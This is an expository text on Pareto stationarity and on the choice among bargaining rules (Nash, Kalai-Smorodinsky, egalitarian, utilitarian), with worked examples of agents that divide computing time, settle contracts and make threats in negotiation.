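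More can go wrong if the decision space isn't convex. When inequalities describe the space, one can add the gradients of the binding constraints to the weighted sum, each with its own non-negative multiplier, as John did. But John's theorem guarantees only that the weights and multipliers are not all zero together, so the agents' weights may all be zero. Kuhn and Tucker, in *Nonlinear Programming* (1951), give an example in which the aim is to maximize x₁, where x₁ and x₂ are non-negative and x₂ is at most (1−x₁)³. This region narrows to a sharp point at (1, 0), which is the best choice. The gradients of the two constraints that meet there are exactly opposite, so they cancel and the weight on the objective has to be zero. The equation would still hold at that point if the aim were to minimize x₁. Kuhn and Tucker rule out such points with an assumption they call a constraint qualification.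 *A Theorem of Fritz John in Mathematical Programming* (Cottle and John, 1963) shows that Kuhn and Tucker's stronger conditions follow whenever a certain multiplier in John's theorem is positive.

### Convex costs

If every agent's cost is convex, stationarity is also sufficient for weak Pareto optimality. A smooth convex cost never falls below its tangent, so for any agreements x and y,

ℓᵢ(y) ≥ ℓᵢ(x) + ∇ℓᵢ(x) · (y − x).

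Let x be stationary with weights βᵢ. Multiply each agent's inequality by its weight and add them up. The gradient terms sum to zero, which leaves

β₁ℓ₁(y) + … + βₙℓₙ(y) ≥ β₁ℓ₁(x) + … + βₙℓₙ(x).

So x minimises the weighted sum of the costs, which makes it at least weakly Pareto optimal. The same conclusion holds on the boundary of a convex decision space, where the gradient terms sum to zero or more.

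The result guarantees strong optimality only if all weights are positive. An agent that is indifferent between all agreements, like the supplier that has no preference about when it delivers, has a gradient of zero everywhere, so giving it all the weight makes every agreement stationary.

When the agents' costs are strictly convex, every Pareto stationary agreement is strongly Pareto optimal, even if some weights are zero, because weak and strong Pareto optimality are then equivalent.

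Gupta and colleagues state this last result for costs that have second derivatives, as do Roy, So and Ma (2023) in *Optimization on Pareto sets*. But the proof doesn't use second derivatives, and Hu and colleagues state the result without assuming they exist.

The depot costs are strictly convex, so the triangle of stationary sites is also the set of Pareto optimal sites. Its corners are the three companies' ideal sites, and each edge contains the sites that would be optimal for two of the companies if the third dropped out. Lovison and Pecci (2014), in *Hierarchical stratification of Pareto sets*, describe the same arrangement for more agents. Roy and colleagues point out that the set of optimal agreements can cross itself even when every cost is quadratic, so Lovison and Pecci are too optimistic when they state that other smooth convex costs bend the triangle without changing how its parts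 fit together. Recording each agreement together with the weights that support it removes the crossing, and the pairs form a smooth surface. But different weights can support the same agreement, so separate parts of the surface may overlap when one discards the weights.

### Optimal agreements with a zero weight

The agreement x = 0 on the line is strongly Pareto optimal, but it is stationary only with weight 1 on agent 1, whose gradient is zero there, and weight 0 on agent 2.

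Kuhn and Tucker excluded such points by restricting their theory to what they called "proper" solutions, for which every weight is positive. Moving from x = 0 to x = 0.01 raises agent 1's cost by 0.0001 and lowers agent 2's by 0.0199. As the step shrinks, agent 1's loss becomes negligible relative to agent 2's gain, and Kuhn and Tucker argued that one would usually accept such a loss.

This is a sensible rule for a planner who cares about several outputs and can trade one against another. It is harder to defend between separate agents, because it requires one agent to accept a loss, however small, for another's benefit. It also makes little difference on the line, where it excludes x = 0 but allows x = 0.001, with weights of 0.999 and 0.001.

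### What goes wrong without convexity

Suppose two agents choose x between −1 and 1, and each has cost −x². Both gradients are zero at x = 0, so that agreement is Pareto stationary for any choice of weights. But each agent's cost there is 0, its maximum, so any other x would be better for both.

An agreement can also be Pareto stationary when one agent would clearly benefit from a small change. Suppose agent 1's cost is −x² and agent 2's is −x. At x = 0, agent 2's gradient is −1, so increasing x would lower its cost. Agent 1's gradient is zero, so weights of 1 and 0 make the agreement stationary. But moving to x = 0.1 lowers agent 1's cost to −0.01 and agent 2's to −0.1. Stationarity misses this improvement because it uses only first-order information, and agent 1's gain is second-order.

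When costs depend on two variables, agents can disagree about one at a Pareto stationary point and still both gain by changing the other. Suppose the costs are x² − y² and (x−1)² − y², with y between −1 and 1. At x = 1/2, y = 0, the gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which cancel with equal weights. The agents disagree about x, and to first order, changing y affects neither cost. But changing y to 0.1 or −0.1 lowers both costs by 0.01. The point is a saddle, meaning that the weighted sum of the costs rises in some directions and falls in others.

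In all three examples, a small move would have helped both agents, but sometimes only a large move will. Suppose two firms are settling the specification x of a shared product, and each has cost 3x⁴ − 4x³ − 12x², which has local minima at x = −1 and x = 2. At x = −1 each firm's cost is −5, and every small change makes both worse off, even though moving to x = 2 would lower each firm's cost to −32. Firms at x = −1 that consider only small revisions to their current design would never find x = 2.

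Smale sketched a similar case in which two consumers trade two goods and one consumer's preferences are not convex. Small trades that benefit both can lead them to a point where no further small trade does, although a large exchange would still make them better off.

### What second derivatives add

Curvature can resolve some cases that gradients cannot. The *Hessian* of agent i's cost, ∇²ℓᵢ(x), is the matrix of its second derivatives. The number v · ∇²ℓᵢ(x)v is positive if the cost curves upwards in direction v and negative if it curves downwards.

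Suppose that x is an interior stationary agreement and that every weight is positive. If a direction raises nobody's cost at first order, it can't lower anybody's either, because the weighted slopes add up to zero. The only directions that could still hide a gain for everyone are therefore those in which every cost is flat at first order. In these directions, one looks at the weighted sum of the Hessians,

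H = β₁∇²ℓ₁(x) + … + βₙ∇²ℓₙ(x).

If v · Hv is positive for every flat direction v, the weighted sum of the costs rises along each of them, so at least one agent is worse off. The agreement is then a *local* Pareto optimum, meaning that no nearby agreement dominates it. In the saddle example, the only flat direction is along y, and both costs have curvature −2 in that direction, so the agreement fails this test.

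The requirement that every weight be positive is easy to overlook. Without it, the agreement x = 0 would pass automatically when the costs are −x² and −x, even though increasing x lowers both. No move away from x = 0 is flat for both agents, so there are no moves to check. Smale's original theorem of this kind, about points that are stable under small trades, doesn't exclude such cases. *Singular Continuation* (Lovison, 2010) restates the theorem with a condition that excludes them.

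A curvature test can't detect a better agreement far away. At x = −1 in the example of the two firms, both costs have curvature 36, so the agreement passes. Lovison notes that such tests can't distinguish global optima from local ones. One has to find the local optima and compare them.

### Changing the scale of a cost

Pareto optimality depends only on how the agents rank agreements. Stationarity comes close to having the same property. Suppose that someone replaces agent i's cost ℓᵢ with f(ℓᵢ), where f is increasing and its slope f′ is positive everywhere. By the chain rule, the new gradient is

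f′(ℓᵢ(x))∇ℓᵢ(x).

The gradient of f(ℓᵢ) at x points the same way as the gradient of ℓᵢ and differs only in length. Dividing each weight βᵢ by f′(ℓᵢ(x)) makes the weighted gradients sum to zero again, and the weights can then be rescaled to add up to 1. Replacing ℓᵢ with f(ℓᵢ) therefore doesn't change which agreements are stationary.

For example, the gradients at x = 1/2 on the line are 1 and −1, which balance with equal weights. If agent 1's cost becomes x⁴, its gradient there falls to 1/2, and the weights become 2/3 and 1/3. The agreement and both agents' preferences are unchanged, so the weights don't measure how much each agent counts.

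*Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (Murthy, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that such changes don't alter the direction of any gradient. Stationarity depends only on those directions and on which gradients are zero, so a mediator can recognise a stationary agreement without knowing how strong each agent's preferences are.

The slope must be positive everywhere because a zero slope can create a new stationary point. If we extend the line to x = 2, where both agents would like to move left, and replace agent 1's cost x² with (x²−4)³, agent 1 ranks all the agreements as before, but the gradient of its new cost is zero at x = 2. That makes x = 2 stationary, even though both agents would still prefer x = 1.

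Rescaling also extends the result about convex costs to some costs that are not convex. For example, log(1+x²) is not convex, because it flattens out away from 0. But it is an increasing function of x² with positive slope, so replacing it with x² changes neither the stationary agreements nor the Pareto optimal ones. Stationary agreements are therefore weakly Pareto optimal whenever such rescaling can make every agent's cost convex.

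### Is stationarity a good standard for an agreement?

A mediator might defend a proposal by pointing out that it is Pareto stationary. One argument for accepting this defence is that no small change would have every agent's consent. At x = 0.3 on the line, for example, one agent or the other would object to any revision. If an interior agreement isn't stationary, every agent would welcome some change to it, so a mediator has no good reason to propose it as it stands.

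Pareto stationarity is also practical to check, because each agent needs to know only how small changes to the current proposal would affect that agent. This is far easier than judging every possible agreement. Gupta and colleagues adopt the condition partly because Pareto optimality is often hard to check, and Murthy and colleagues consider stationarity the more appropriate goal when costs aren't convex, as is usual for neural networks.

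By Gordan's theorem, there is always a short proof of whether a proposal is stationary. If it is, the mediator can publish the weights, and anyone who knows the gradients can check that their weighted sum is zero. If it isn't, an objector can name a direction that lowers every cost. A single better agreement is enough to refute Pareto optimality, but without convexity there may be no short way to confirm it.

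The argument from consent doesn't hold in general, because stationarity means only that no change gives every agent a first-order gain. For example, when two agents both have cost −x², the agreement x = 0 is stationary, but both would consent to any change because it would lower both their costs. If the costs are strictly convex, the argument does hold. Every stationary agreement is then strongly Pareto optimal, and any change would make at least one agent worse off.

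The way the agents reach an agreement can partly make up for this. If they start from the status quo and make only changes that lower everyone's cost, the agreement can't be worse for anyone than the status quo, whatever the shape of the cost functions. A stationary agreement that a mediator simply announces could be worse for some of them.

A more serious objection is that stationarity is a weak condition. On the line, every agreement between 0 and 1 is Pareto stationary, including x = 0, which gives agent 2 nothing. Any one agent's ideal point is also stationary if it is in the interior, however many other agents there are and however badly they do, because all the weight can be put on that agent.

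Adding agents never stops a stationary agreement from being stationary, because the new agents can be given zero weight. Other agreements usually become stationary too. If a fourth company with premises at (4, 4) joins the depot talks, the triangle of stationary sites becomes a square with twice the area. Lovison notes that when there are more agents than variables, the set of stationary points typically has as many dimensions as the decision space. The condition may therefore rule out very little when a large group is deciding a few numbers.

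Gradients are also a poor guide for choosing among Pareto stationary agreements. Suppose a mediator wants the Pareto optimal agreement that harms an outsider least. Roy and colleagues show two pairs of quadratic costs that have the same gradients at a point x, although the optimal agreements near x lie in different directions. A mediator that sees only the gradients at x can't tell which pair it has, so it doesn't know which neighbouring agreements are optimal or whether one of them would be better for the outsider. More generally, they prove that any test that uses only the gradients at a single point, and never rejects the best choice, must also accept almost every other stationary point.

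Many agreements have no gradients because the options are discrete. For example, two agents choosing among three fixed contracts can't make a small change to any of them. In such cases the agents have to compare the options directly. When there are only a few, they can easily check Pareto optimality itself.

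## Which Pareto optimal agreement is fair?

Suppose two agents must divide a day of computing time between the firms they work for. Agent 1's firm gets a share s, and agent 2's firm gets the rest. Agent 1's utility is 2s and agent 2's is √(1−s). If they fail to agree, neither firm gets any time and both utilities are 0. Giving one firm more means giving the other less, so every division is Pareto optimal, including s = 0 and s = 1.

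Economists have proposed many rules for choosing among such agreements, and most of the debate concerns four of them. In the formulas below, uᵢ is agent i's utility from the agreement, dᵢ is its utility at the disagreement point, and mᵢ is its highest possible utility from any individually rational agreement.

- The *Nash solution* maximises the product of the gains, (u₁−d₁)(u₂−d₂).
- The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution*, from 1975, gives both agents the same fraction of their greatest possible gain, so (u₁−d₁)/(m₁−d₁) = (u₂−d₂)/(m₂−d₂), and makes that fraction as large as possible.
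- The *egalitarian solution* gives both agents the same gain, u₁−d₁ = u₂−d₂, and makes it as large as possible. It belongs to a family of rules that Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, introduced.
- The *utilitarian solution* maximises the sum, u₁+u₂.

Applied to the computing time, they give four very different answers.

| Rule | Equation for s | Agent 1's share | Utility to agent 1 | Utility to agent 2 |
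|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | s = 2(1−s) | 0.667 | 1.333 | 0.577 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | s = √(1−s) | 0.618 | 1.236 | 0.618 |
| Egalitarian | 2s = √(1−s) | 0.390 | 0.781 | 0.781 |
| Utilitarian | 2 = 1/(2√(1−s)) | 0.938 | 1.875 | 0.250 |

The utilitarian idea is that time should go to whichever agent gains the most utility from it. Agent 1 gains utility at a constant rate of 2 per unit of time. Agent 2 gains faster at first, but its rate falls to 2 once it has a sixteenth of the day, so agent 1 gets the rest.

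On the egalitarian view, both agents should benefit equally. Agent 1 gets more utility from each hour, so it needs fewer hours to be as well off as agent 2.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get. Agent 1 could get at most 2 and agent 2 at most 1, and each gets 61.8 percent of its maximum.

The Nash rule compares percentage changes in the agents' gains. At s = 2/3, moving a hundredth of the day from agent 2 to agent 1 would raise agent 1's gain by 1.5 percent and lower agent 2's by about the same percentage. At any smaller s, the transfer would raise agent 1's gain by a larger percentage than it lowered agent 2's, so the Nash rule would favor it.

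### The axioms

All four rules look reasonable as formulas, so it helps to see how each behaves across different problems. Let S be the convex feasible set, d the disagreement point, and f(S, d) the pair of utilities that a rule selects.

- *Symmetry*: if swapping the agents leaves the problem unchanged, they get the same utility. In symbols, if (b, a) is in S whenever (a, b) is, and d₁ = d₂, then f₁(S, d) = f₂(S, d).
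- *Scale invariance*: changing the zero or the unit of an agent's utility doesn't change the agreement. If aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ replaces each uᵢ, with aᵢ > 0, the selected utilities become aᵢfᵢ(S, d) + bᵢ.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: removing options that the rule did not select makes no difference. If T is part of S and f(S, d) is in T, then f(T, d) = f(S, d).
- *Monotonicity*: an agent doesn't lose when its prospects improve. Let g_S(u₁) be the most agent 2 can get in S while agent 1 gets at least u₁. If m₁ is the same in S and T, and g_S(u₁) ≤ g_T(u₁) for every u₁, then f₂(S, d) ≤ f₂(T, d). The same holds with the agents' roles swapped.

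| Axiom | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Scale invariance | yes | yes | no | no |
| Independence | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Monotonicity | no | yes | yes | no |

(The utilitarian column assumes that only one agreement maximises the sum.)

Only the Nash rule is efficient and satisfies the first three axioms. If monotonicity replaces independence, the only such rule is the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. No efficient rule satisfies all four axioms. Rachmilevitch notes that the egalitarian rule violates only one standard requirement, that equivalent ways of writing an agent's utility should lead to the same agreement.

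### Why Nash's axioms lead to a product

Nash proved in less than a page that only one rule satisfies the axioms. He set the disagreement point at (0, 0) and let (p, q) be the feasible point with the largest product of utilities. He then divided agent 1's utilities by p and agent 2's by q, which scale invariance allows, so that (p, q) became (1, 1).

After this change, no feasible point has u₁+u₂ above 2. To see why, suppose that (a, b) did. The agents could then hold a lottery that gives (a, b) with a small probability t and (1, 1) otherwise. The product of their expected utilities would be

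(1 + t(a−1))(1 + t(b−1)) = 1 + t(a+b−2) + t²(a−1)(b−1).

The second term is positive and, when t is small, much larger than the third. The product would therefore exceed 1, but 1 is the maximum.

So the feasible set fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the agents and has one side on the line u₁+u₂ = 2. If everything in the square were feasible, the choice would be (1, 1) by symmetry and efficiency. The actual feasible set lies inside the square and contains (1, 1), so by independence (1, 1) is also the choice there. Undoing the change of scale gives (p, q).

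In the computing example, the proof multiplies agent 1's utility by 3/4 and agent 2's by √3. On those scales, the Nash division gives both agents a utility of 1, and no other division has a higher sum, so it is also the egalitarian and the utilitarian choice. An egalitarian or utilitarian who rejects the Nash division must therefore think that the two agents' utilities should be compared on different scales.

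### Efficiency without assuming it

If a rule must give both agents some gain, independence and scale invariance together rule out waste, which is why Roth could drop the efficiency axiom. For example, suppose two agents split a dollar and value money in proportion to the amount, and the rule wastes half the dollar by giving each agent 25 cents. If only 50 cents is available, (25, 25) is still feasible, so independence requires the rule to select it again. But the new problem is the old one with every utility halved, so scale invariance requires (12.5, 12.5), and the rule can't satisfy both axioms.

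In general, let z be the selected point, and suppose that another feasible point t is at least as good for both agents and better for one. Multiply agent 1's utilities by z₁/t₁ and agent 2's by z₂/t₂, which moves t to z. If the agents are free to throw utility away, the rescaled feasible set lies inside the original one. Since it contains z, independence requires the choice from it to be z, but scale invariance requires the choice to be (z₁²/t₁, z₂²/t₂), which is a different point. This contradiction depends on z₁ and z₂ being positive, because rescaling zero leaves it at zero, so Roth uses the requirement that both agents gain here.

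The theorem holds for any number of agents. Roth also noted that the usual form of individual rationality, which allows agents to gain nothing, is enough for the Nash solution as long as the rule doesn't always choose disagreement. Anbarci and Sun (2011), in *Weakest collective rationality and the Nash bargaining solution*, found an axiom weaker than both Roth's condition and weak Pareto optimality that still yields the Nash solution.

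Symmetry also adds little to the case for multiplying gains. *Social Contract II* (Binmore, 1988) describes the solutions that remain without it, the weighted Nash solutions, which maximise (u₁−d₁)^α(u₂−d₂)^β for some positive α and β. Symmetry only makes the exponents equal. If α is twice β, agent 1's share of the computing time rises from 0.667 to 0.8. Since few people object to both agents gaining something, the case for multiplying gains depends mostly on independence and scale invariance.

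### Lost opportunities

Critics attack the independence axiom most. Suppose two agents would split a dollar equally, and then a regulation caps agent 2's share at 50 cents. The equal split is still available, so the Nash solution stays the same. Agent 2 now gets its maximum possible share, while agent 1 gets half of its own. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) quotes the economist William Thomson, who asked about an agent whose options have shrunk in this way, "why should the compromise be prevented from moving against him?" The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule instead gives about 67 cents to agent 1 and 33 to agent 2.

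Nash's answer was that if both agents regard the equal split as fair when every deal is available, they should be willing to promise each other not to pursue certain other deals. That promise puts them in the smaller problem, and it would be odd if giving up deals they weren't going to make changed what is fair. This argument is persuasive when the agents choose to give up the deals, but less so when somebody else removes them, because agent 2 never had to agree to the cap.

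Binmore defends the axiom differently. In many negotiation games, each side picks a strategy, and they fail to agree if the strategies lead to an infeasible outcome. Removing options that the players weren't going to reach leaves the same strategies in equilibrium, so the outcome shouldn't change. This supports independence as a prediction about such games, but it doesn't help an arbitrator decide what agent 1 deserves after the cap.

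The rival axiom is also appealing. Suppose that two agents can choose contracts worth (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0) to them, or any lottery over these. All four rules select (6, 6). Adding a fourth contract worth (10, 5) improves agent 2's prospects, because for any given payoff to agent 1, agent 2 can now get at least as much as before. Yet the Nash and utilitarian rules switch to the new contract, and agent 2's payoff falls from 6 to 5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules select a lottery that gives each agent an expected 6.67.

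Binmore doubts that better prospects should always bring a better result, because in standard models of negotiation they don't. The economist Hervé Moulin did design a game whose outcome is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The players bid probabilities for the right to make a proposal. A referee then runs a lottery that carries out the accepted proposal with the winning probability and otherwise leaves the players with the status quo. Binmore asks who would organise this game and what would make the players obey its rules.

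*Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (Kapeller and Steinerberger, 2017) gives another reason to worry about the Nash rule, using a problem with the same shape as the four contracts. On the scale used here, the disagreement point is (2, 1), and the Nash solution is again (10, 5). A divorcing couple will apply the rule to all their property, but either of them can first ask a court to decide who owns a vase. The court decides at random, which shifts the disagreement point a little in a random direction. Agent 1 already has the most it can get, so some shifts lower its utility and none raises it. On average, a shift of size ε lowers agent 1's utility by about 0.35ε and raises agent 2's by about 0.17ε. Agent 2 therefore has a reason to go to court over the vase, and then over other items, even though the court is impartial. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also gives agent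 2 a reason to litigate, but a much weaker one, proportional to ε².

### When more options hurt

The monotonicity axiom above protects agent 2 only if agent 1's best possible outcome stays the same. Suppose the agents start with one possible contract, worth 1 to each. They then discover another, worth 10 to agent 1 and nothing to agent 2, and they can randomise between the two. Agent 2's utility falls from 1 to 0.56 under the Nash rule, to 0.53 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and to 0 under the utilitarian rule. It stays at 1 under the egalitarian rule.

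If agent 2 expected this, it would try to prevent the discovery. Samet and Kalai proved in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (1985) that, given some weak further axioms, only egalitarian solutions ensure that new opportunities never hurt anyone. They also showed that self-interested players will cooperate fully only if they have this guarantee. The guarantee matters for software agents that search for deals together, because each has to decide whether to reveal an option it has found.

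The guarantee can sacrifice a lot of value, because in this example the valuable new contract goes unused under the egalitarian rule. The rule can also conflict with strong Pareto optimality. In the delivery example, Tuesday was worth (5, 8) and Thursday (5, 5). If failing to agree is worth 0 to both agents, equal gains require Thursday, although Tuesday dominates it. A modified rule avoids this by maximising the smaller gain first and then, among the agreements that tie, the larger gain, which selects Tuesday.

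With three or more agents, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule has the same difficulty. Suppose that one contract is worth (1, 0, 1) to three agents and another is worth (0, 1, 1). Choosing between them by a fair coin toss gives expected utilities of (1/2, 1/2, 1). Giving each agent an equal fraction of its maximum utility would require the third agent to give up half of its utility without benefiting anyone.

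### Which rules need comparable utilities?

Multiplying agent 1's utility for computing time by five, to 10s, doesn't change its preferences. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky shares stay the same, but agent 1's egalitarian share falls from 0.390 to 0.095, and its utilitarian share rises from 0.938 to 0.9975. Both the egalitarian and utilitarian rules count agent 1 as getting five times as much from every hour. The egalitarian rule therefore gives it less time, to keep the agents' utilities equal, while the utilitarian rule gives it more, to maximize their sum.

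*The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes two views of utility behind this split. In the first, utilities only represent an individual's choices, including choices between lotteries, and their units can't be compared between individuals. In the second, utilities measure something concrete, such as how much an agent is willing to pay. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules need only the first kind of utility. The egalitarian and utilitarian rules need the second, though the utilitarian rule needs only the units to be comparable, because adding a constant to an agent's utility doesn't change which agreement has the largest sum.

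The usual objection to the egalitarian rule is that equal gains depend on arbitrary units. Its defenders can reply that the units are often not arbitrary. Two trading firms that care about profit can measure their gains in dollars, and most people understand what an equal profit means. Binmore thinks that ethical decisions require comparisons between people, but he insists that nobody can just declare that utilities measure "intensities of need". Without a theory of how to measure need, the choice of scale will hide a value judgement. Measuring gains in dollars is still partly open to this objection, because a dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one.

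Saglam credits the egalitarian solution to the philosopher John Rawls. But Rawls's principle of favouring the worst off compared people's shares of things like income and opportunity rather than their utilities, partly to avoid this problem.

Utilitarianism raises the same question about units, and it sets no lower limit on what one agent may receive. In the computing example, agent 2 gets a sixteenth of the day, which is worth 0.25 to it. If it could rent 9 percent of a day elsewhere, worth √0.09 = 0.3, it would reject the utilitarian division. A mediator can avoid this by maximising the sum over individually rational agreements only, but agent 2 then gets only 0.3, the same as it would get by renting elsewhere.

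Harsanyi defended such sacrifices by asking what people would choose if they didn't know who they were going to be. Someone with an even chance of being either agent expects a utility of about 1.06 from the utilitarian division, 0.96 from the Nash division and 0.78 from the egalitarian one. The argument is most convincing when the same parties face many decisions and can expect their roles to vary, and much less convincing to an agent that knows it is agent 2 and will bargain only once.

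### The price of caution

The Nash rule avoids comparing utilities, but it makes an agent's share depend on its attitude to risk. Agent 2 is risk-averse, since it is indifferent between a quarter of the day for certain and a coin toss for the whole day, both of which have an expected utility of 0.5. Under the Nash rule it gets a third of the day, whereas it would get half if it were risk-neutral, with utility 1−s. A far more cautious agent, with utility (1−s)^0.1, would get only an eleventh. Caution also reduces agent 2's share under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, but by less, from a half to 0.382.

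This makes sense as a prediction, because a party that dreads a breakdown in the talks will concede more to avoid one. Binmore says that liking the result is as irrelevant as liking the answer to a sum, and he agrees with critics that the Nash solution has no merit as an ethical concept. That is a problem for any mediator that uses the rule to be fair. Poor people are often more cautious about money because they can't afford to lose it, so the rule will tend to give them less. It also gives agents a reason to hide their caution from the mediator.

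However, Roth and Uriel Rothblum showed in 1982 that a more risk-averse agent can do better under the Nash rule when the agreements themselves are gambles, because the other side has to offer more to make a gamble acceptable.

### Agreements that cannot be mixed

Nash's proof assumes a convex feasible set, but a mediator may have to choose one of a few fixed contracts. Suppose three contracts are worth (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) to two agents. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all select (4, 4), which maximizing a weighted sum of the agents' utilities would never select. If the agents can toss a coin, all three rules instead select a fair toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10), which gives each agent an expected 5.

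Without lotteries, the axioms need revision. If the only deals give the two agents utilities of (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), requiring equal utilities would leave them with no deal. Peitler therefore lets a rule return several acceptable agreements and requires only that the whole set be symmetric. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule can also become inefficient. Suppose that either agent can get up to 1 provided the other gets at most 0.4. In the version Peitler examines, each agent gets 0.4, although one of them could get 1 without the other getting less.

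Peitler's own axioms, which include the ban on preferring a coin toss to both of its outcomes, select the *relative utilitarian* rule. This rule rescales each agent's utility to 0 at the disagreement point and 1 at the agent's best outcome, then maximises the sum. In the computing example, it maximises s + √(1−s), which gives agent 1 a share of 0.75. The rule is scale-invariant, so the objection about units does not apply. It also takes lost opportunities into account, because Peitler weakens independence so that it applies only when removing options leaves every agent's best outcome unchanged.

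But the rule can't choose between splits in the simplest case, where two agents divide a dollar and each values money in proportion to the amount. Every split then has the same relative sum, so the rule allows all of them, including those that give one agent everything. Peitler thinks it is legitimate to break such ties with a second principle such as equality, but then the split is fair because of the second principle.

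Nakada and Nakamura keep Nash's products but give up the assumption that one formula must rank every pair of agreements. In their example, a mediator may be unable to rank an equal agreement E against an unequal agreement U with a higher total. Suppose an improved version of E then becomes available, better for everyone but still hard to compare with U. The natural response is to keep U and the improved version and drop E. This violates the usual form of independence for rules that can select several agreements. Since E and U were both acceptable before, that condition requires E to remain acceptable if U does.

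Replacing that axiom with weaker ones gives a class of *coarse Nash solutions*. One kind suits a mediator who isn't sure how much weight each agent should have. It accepts an agreement unless some other agreement has a higher weighted product for every weighting the mediator considers reasonable. In the computing example, if agent 1's exponent could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and the two exponents sum to 1, the acceptable shares for agent 1 run from 0.571 to 0.75. That range includes the Kalai-Smorodinsky share and excludes the egalitarian and utilitarian ones. The most permissive solution in the class accepts every weakly Pareto optimal agreement, so it doesn't help the mediator choose among them.

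### Offers, counteroffers and patience

Rubinstein's game of alternating offers supports the Nash solution without relying on the axioms. Suppose that the agents divide the computing time in this way, and each round of delay multiplies both utilities by δ, a number slightly below 1. Let s be the share agent 1 proposes for itself and r the share agent 2 offers agent 1 when it is agent 2's turn. Each proposer offers just enough to make the other indifferent between accepting now and making its own proposal a round later:

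√(1−s) = δ√(1−r) and 2r = δ · 2s.

Solving these gives s = (1+δ)/(1+δ+δ²). Agent 1 proposes 0.701 for itself when δ is 0.9 and 0.670 when δ is 0.99. As δ approaches 1, its share approaches the Nash solution of 2/3.

Both proposals have the same product of utilities, because moving from agent 1's proposal to agent 2's multiplies agent 1's utility by δ and divides agent 2's by δ. As δ approaches 1, the proposals converge, and they can only do so at the point on the frontier with the largest product.

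The result depends on ruling out empty threats. Agent 2 might announce that it will refuse anything less than 90 percent of the day, and if agent 1 believed this, its best response would be to give in. Rubinstein requires each agent's planned response to be in its own interest at the time the agent would carry it out. Agent 2 wouldn't refuse 80 percent if holding out would bring it less, so agent 1 can ignore the announcement.

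*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) shows how much the split depends on patience. If two agents divide a dollar and agent 1 discounts the future twice as fast as agent 2, agent 1 gets only a third when offers follow each other quickly. If each round instead costs the agents a fixed amount and agent 1 moves first, it gets the whole dollar when its cost is lower than agent 2's, and only an amount equal to agent 2's cost when its cost is higher.

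The prediction can fail when money is not perfectly divisible. If the agents can divide the dollar only into whole cents and a round of delay reduces its value to them by less than 1 percent, any division can be an equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues think this rarely matters, because bargainers usually perceive small amounts of money more finely than small delays. That may be true of people, but programs that exchange offers within milliseconds lose almost nothing in a round and can measure the delay precisely.

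Like impatience, the risk that talks could break down at any moment can push agents to settle. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) shows that the outcome again approaches the Nash solution when this risk is small.

These models describe what self-interested agents would do, and according to the 1989 survey, such models have only "peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement is. But they give a mediator one practical reason to use the Nash rule. If the agents would reach roughly that agreement by themselves, neither has much to gain by dismissing the mediator and haggling.

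### What would happen without a deal?

Every rule here except the utilitarian one depends on the disagreement point, and that point isn't always obvious. Suppose two agents are splitting a dollar and agent 2 has an outside offer worth 30 cents. A common practice is to set the disagreement point at (0, 30), which gives agent 2 its 30 cents plus half of the remaining 70, for a total of 65 cents.

Binmore argues that this is usually a mistake, and that the disagreement point should be what the agents get while they are still negotiating. For a union and an employer, that means their incomes during a strike. If both agents get nothing during the talks, patient agents split the dollar equally. Agent 2's outside offer of 30 cents doesn't help it, because its threat to leave isn't credible when staying brings 50. If the outside offer were worth 60 cents, agent 2 would get exactly 60, since agent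 1 would have to match it.

Nash's first paper excluded threats to do harm by assuming that neither party can affect the other without its consent. Nash's 1953 paper dropped this assumption and treated threats as moves that the parties choose before they bargain.

Suppose two firms' agents are dividing a saving of $100,000, and agent 1 can commit to disrupting agent 2's business if the talks fail. The disruption would cost agent 2's firm $60,000 and agent 1's firm $20,000, so the disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−20, −60), in thousands of dollars. A deal now leaves the firms $180,000 better off in total than disagreement would. If they split that gain equally, agent 1's firm ends up with $70,000 and agent 2's with $30,000. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all give this result, so agent 1's firm gets $20,000 more than it would have without the threat, even though the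 threat is never carried out. In this example, a threat benefits the side making it whenever carrying it out would cost the other side more.

Rawls denied that a just distribution could depend on threat advantage. In his theory, people choose principles of justice from an *original position* in which they don't know their own place in society, so they can't exploit their power. Binmore objects that Rawls, like Harsanyi, leaves out the state of nature, the situation people would be in without an agreement. The agreement could then leave some people worse off than they would be without it, and they would have no selfish reason to keep to it.

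In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier keeps the starting point but excludes from it whatever people have gained by making others worse off. From this position, he applies and defends a bargaining rule that, for two people, is equivalent to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. He also argues that threats between rational bargainers are not credible, because rational bargainers reach agreement and so never carry out their threats.

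Binmore replies that what rational bargainers agree on depends on what would happen if they didn't agree, even though they always do. A threat can therefore affect a deal without being carried out. But Binmore accepts part of Gauthier's conclusion for a different reason. Unless something enforces the commitment to a threat, the other side can ignore it if carrying it out would hurt the side that made it. Agent 1's threat would cost its firm $20,000, so it works only if agent 1 can't back down. People find it difficult to bind themselves in this way. A firm could more easily program its agent to carry out the threat automatically and let the other side inspect the code.

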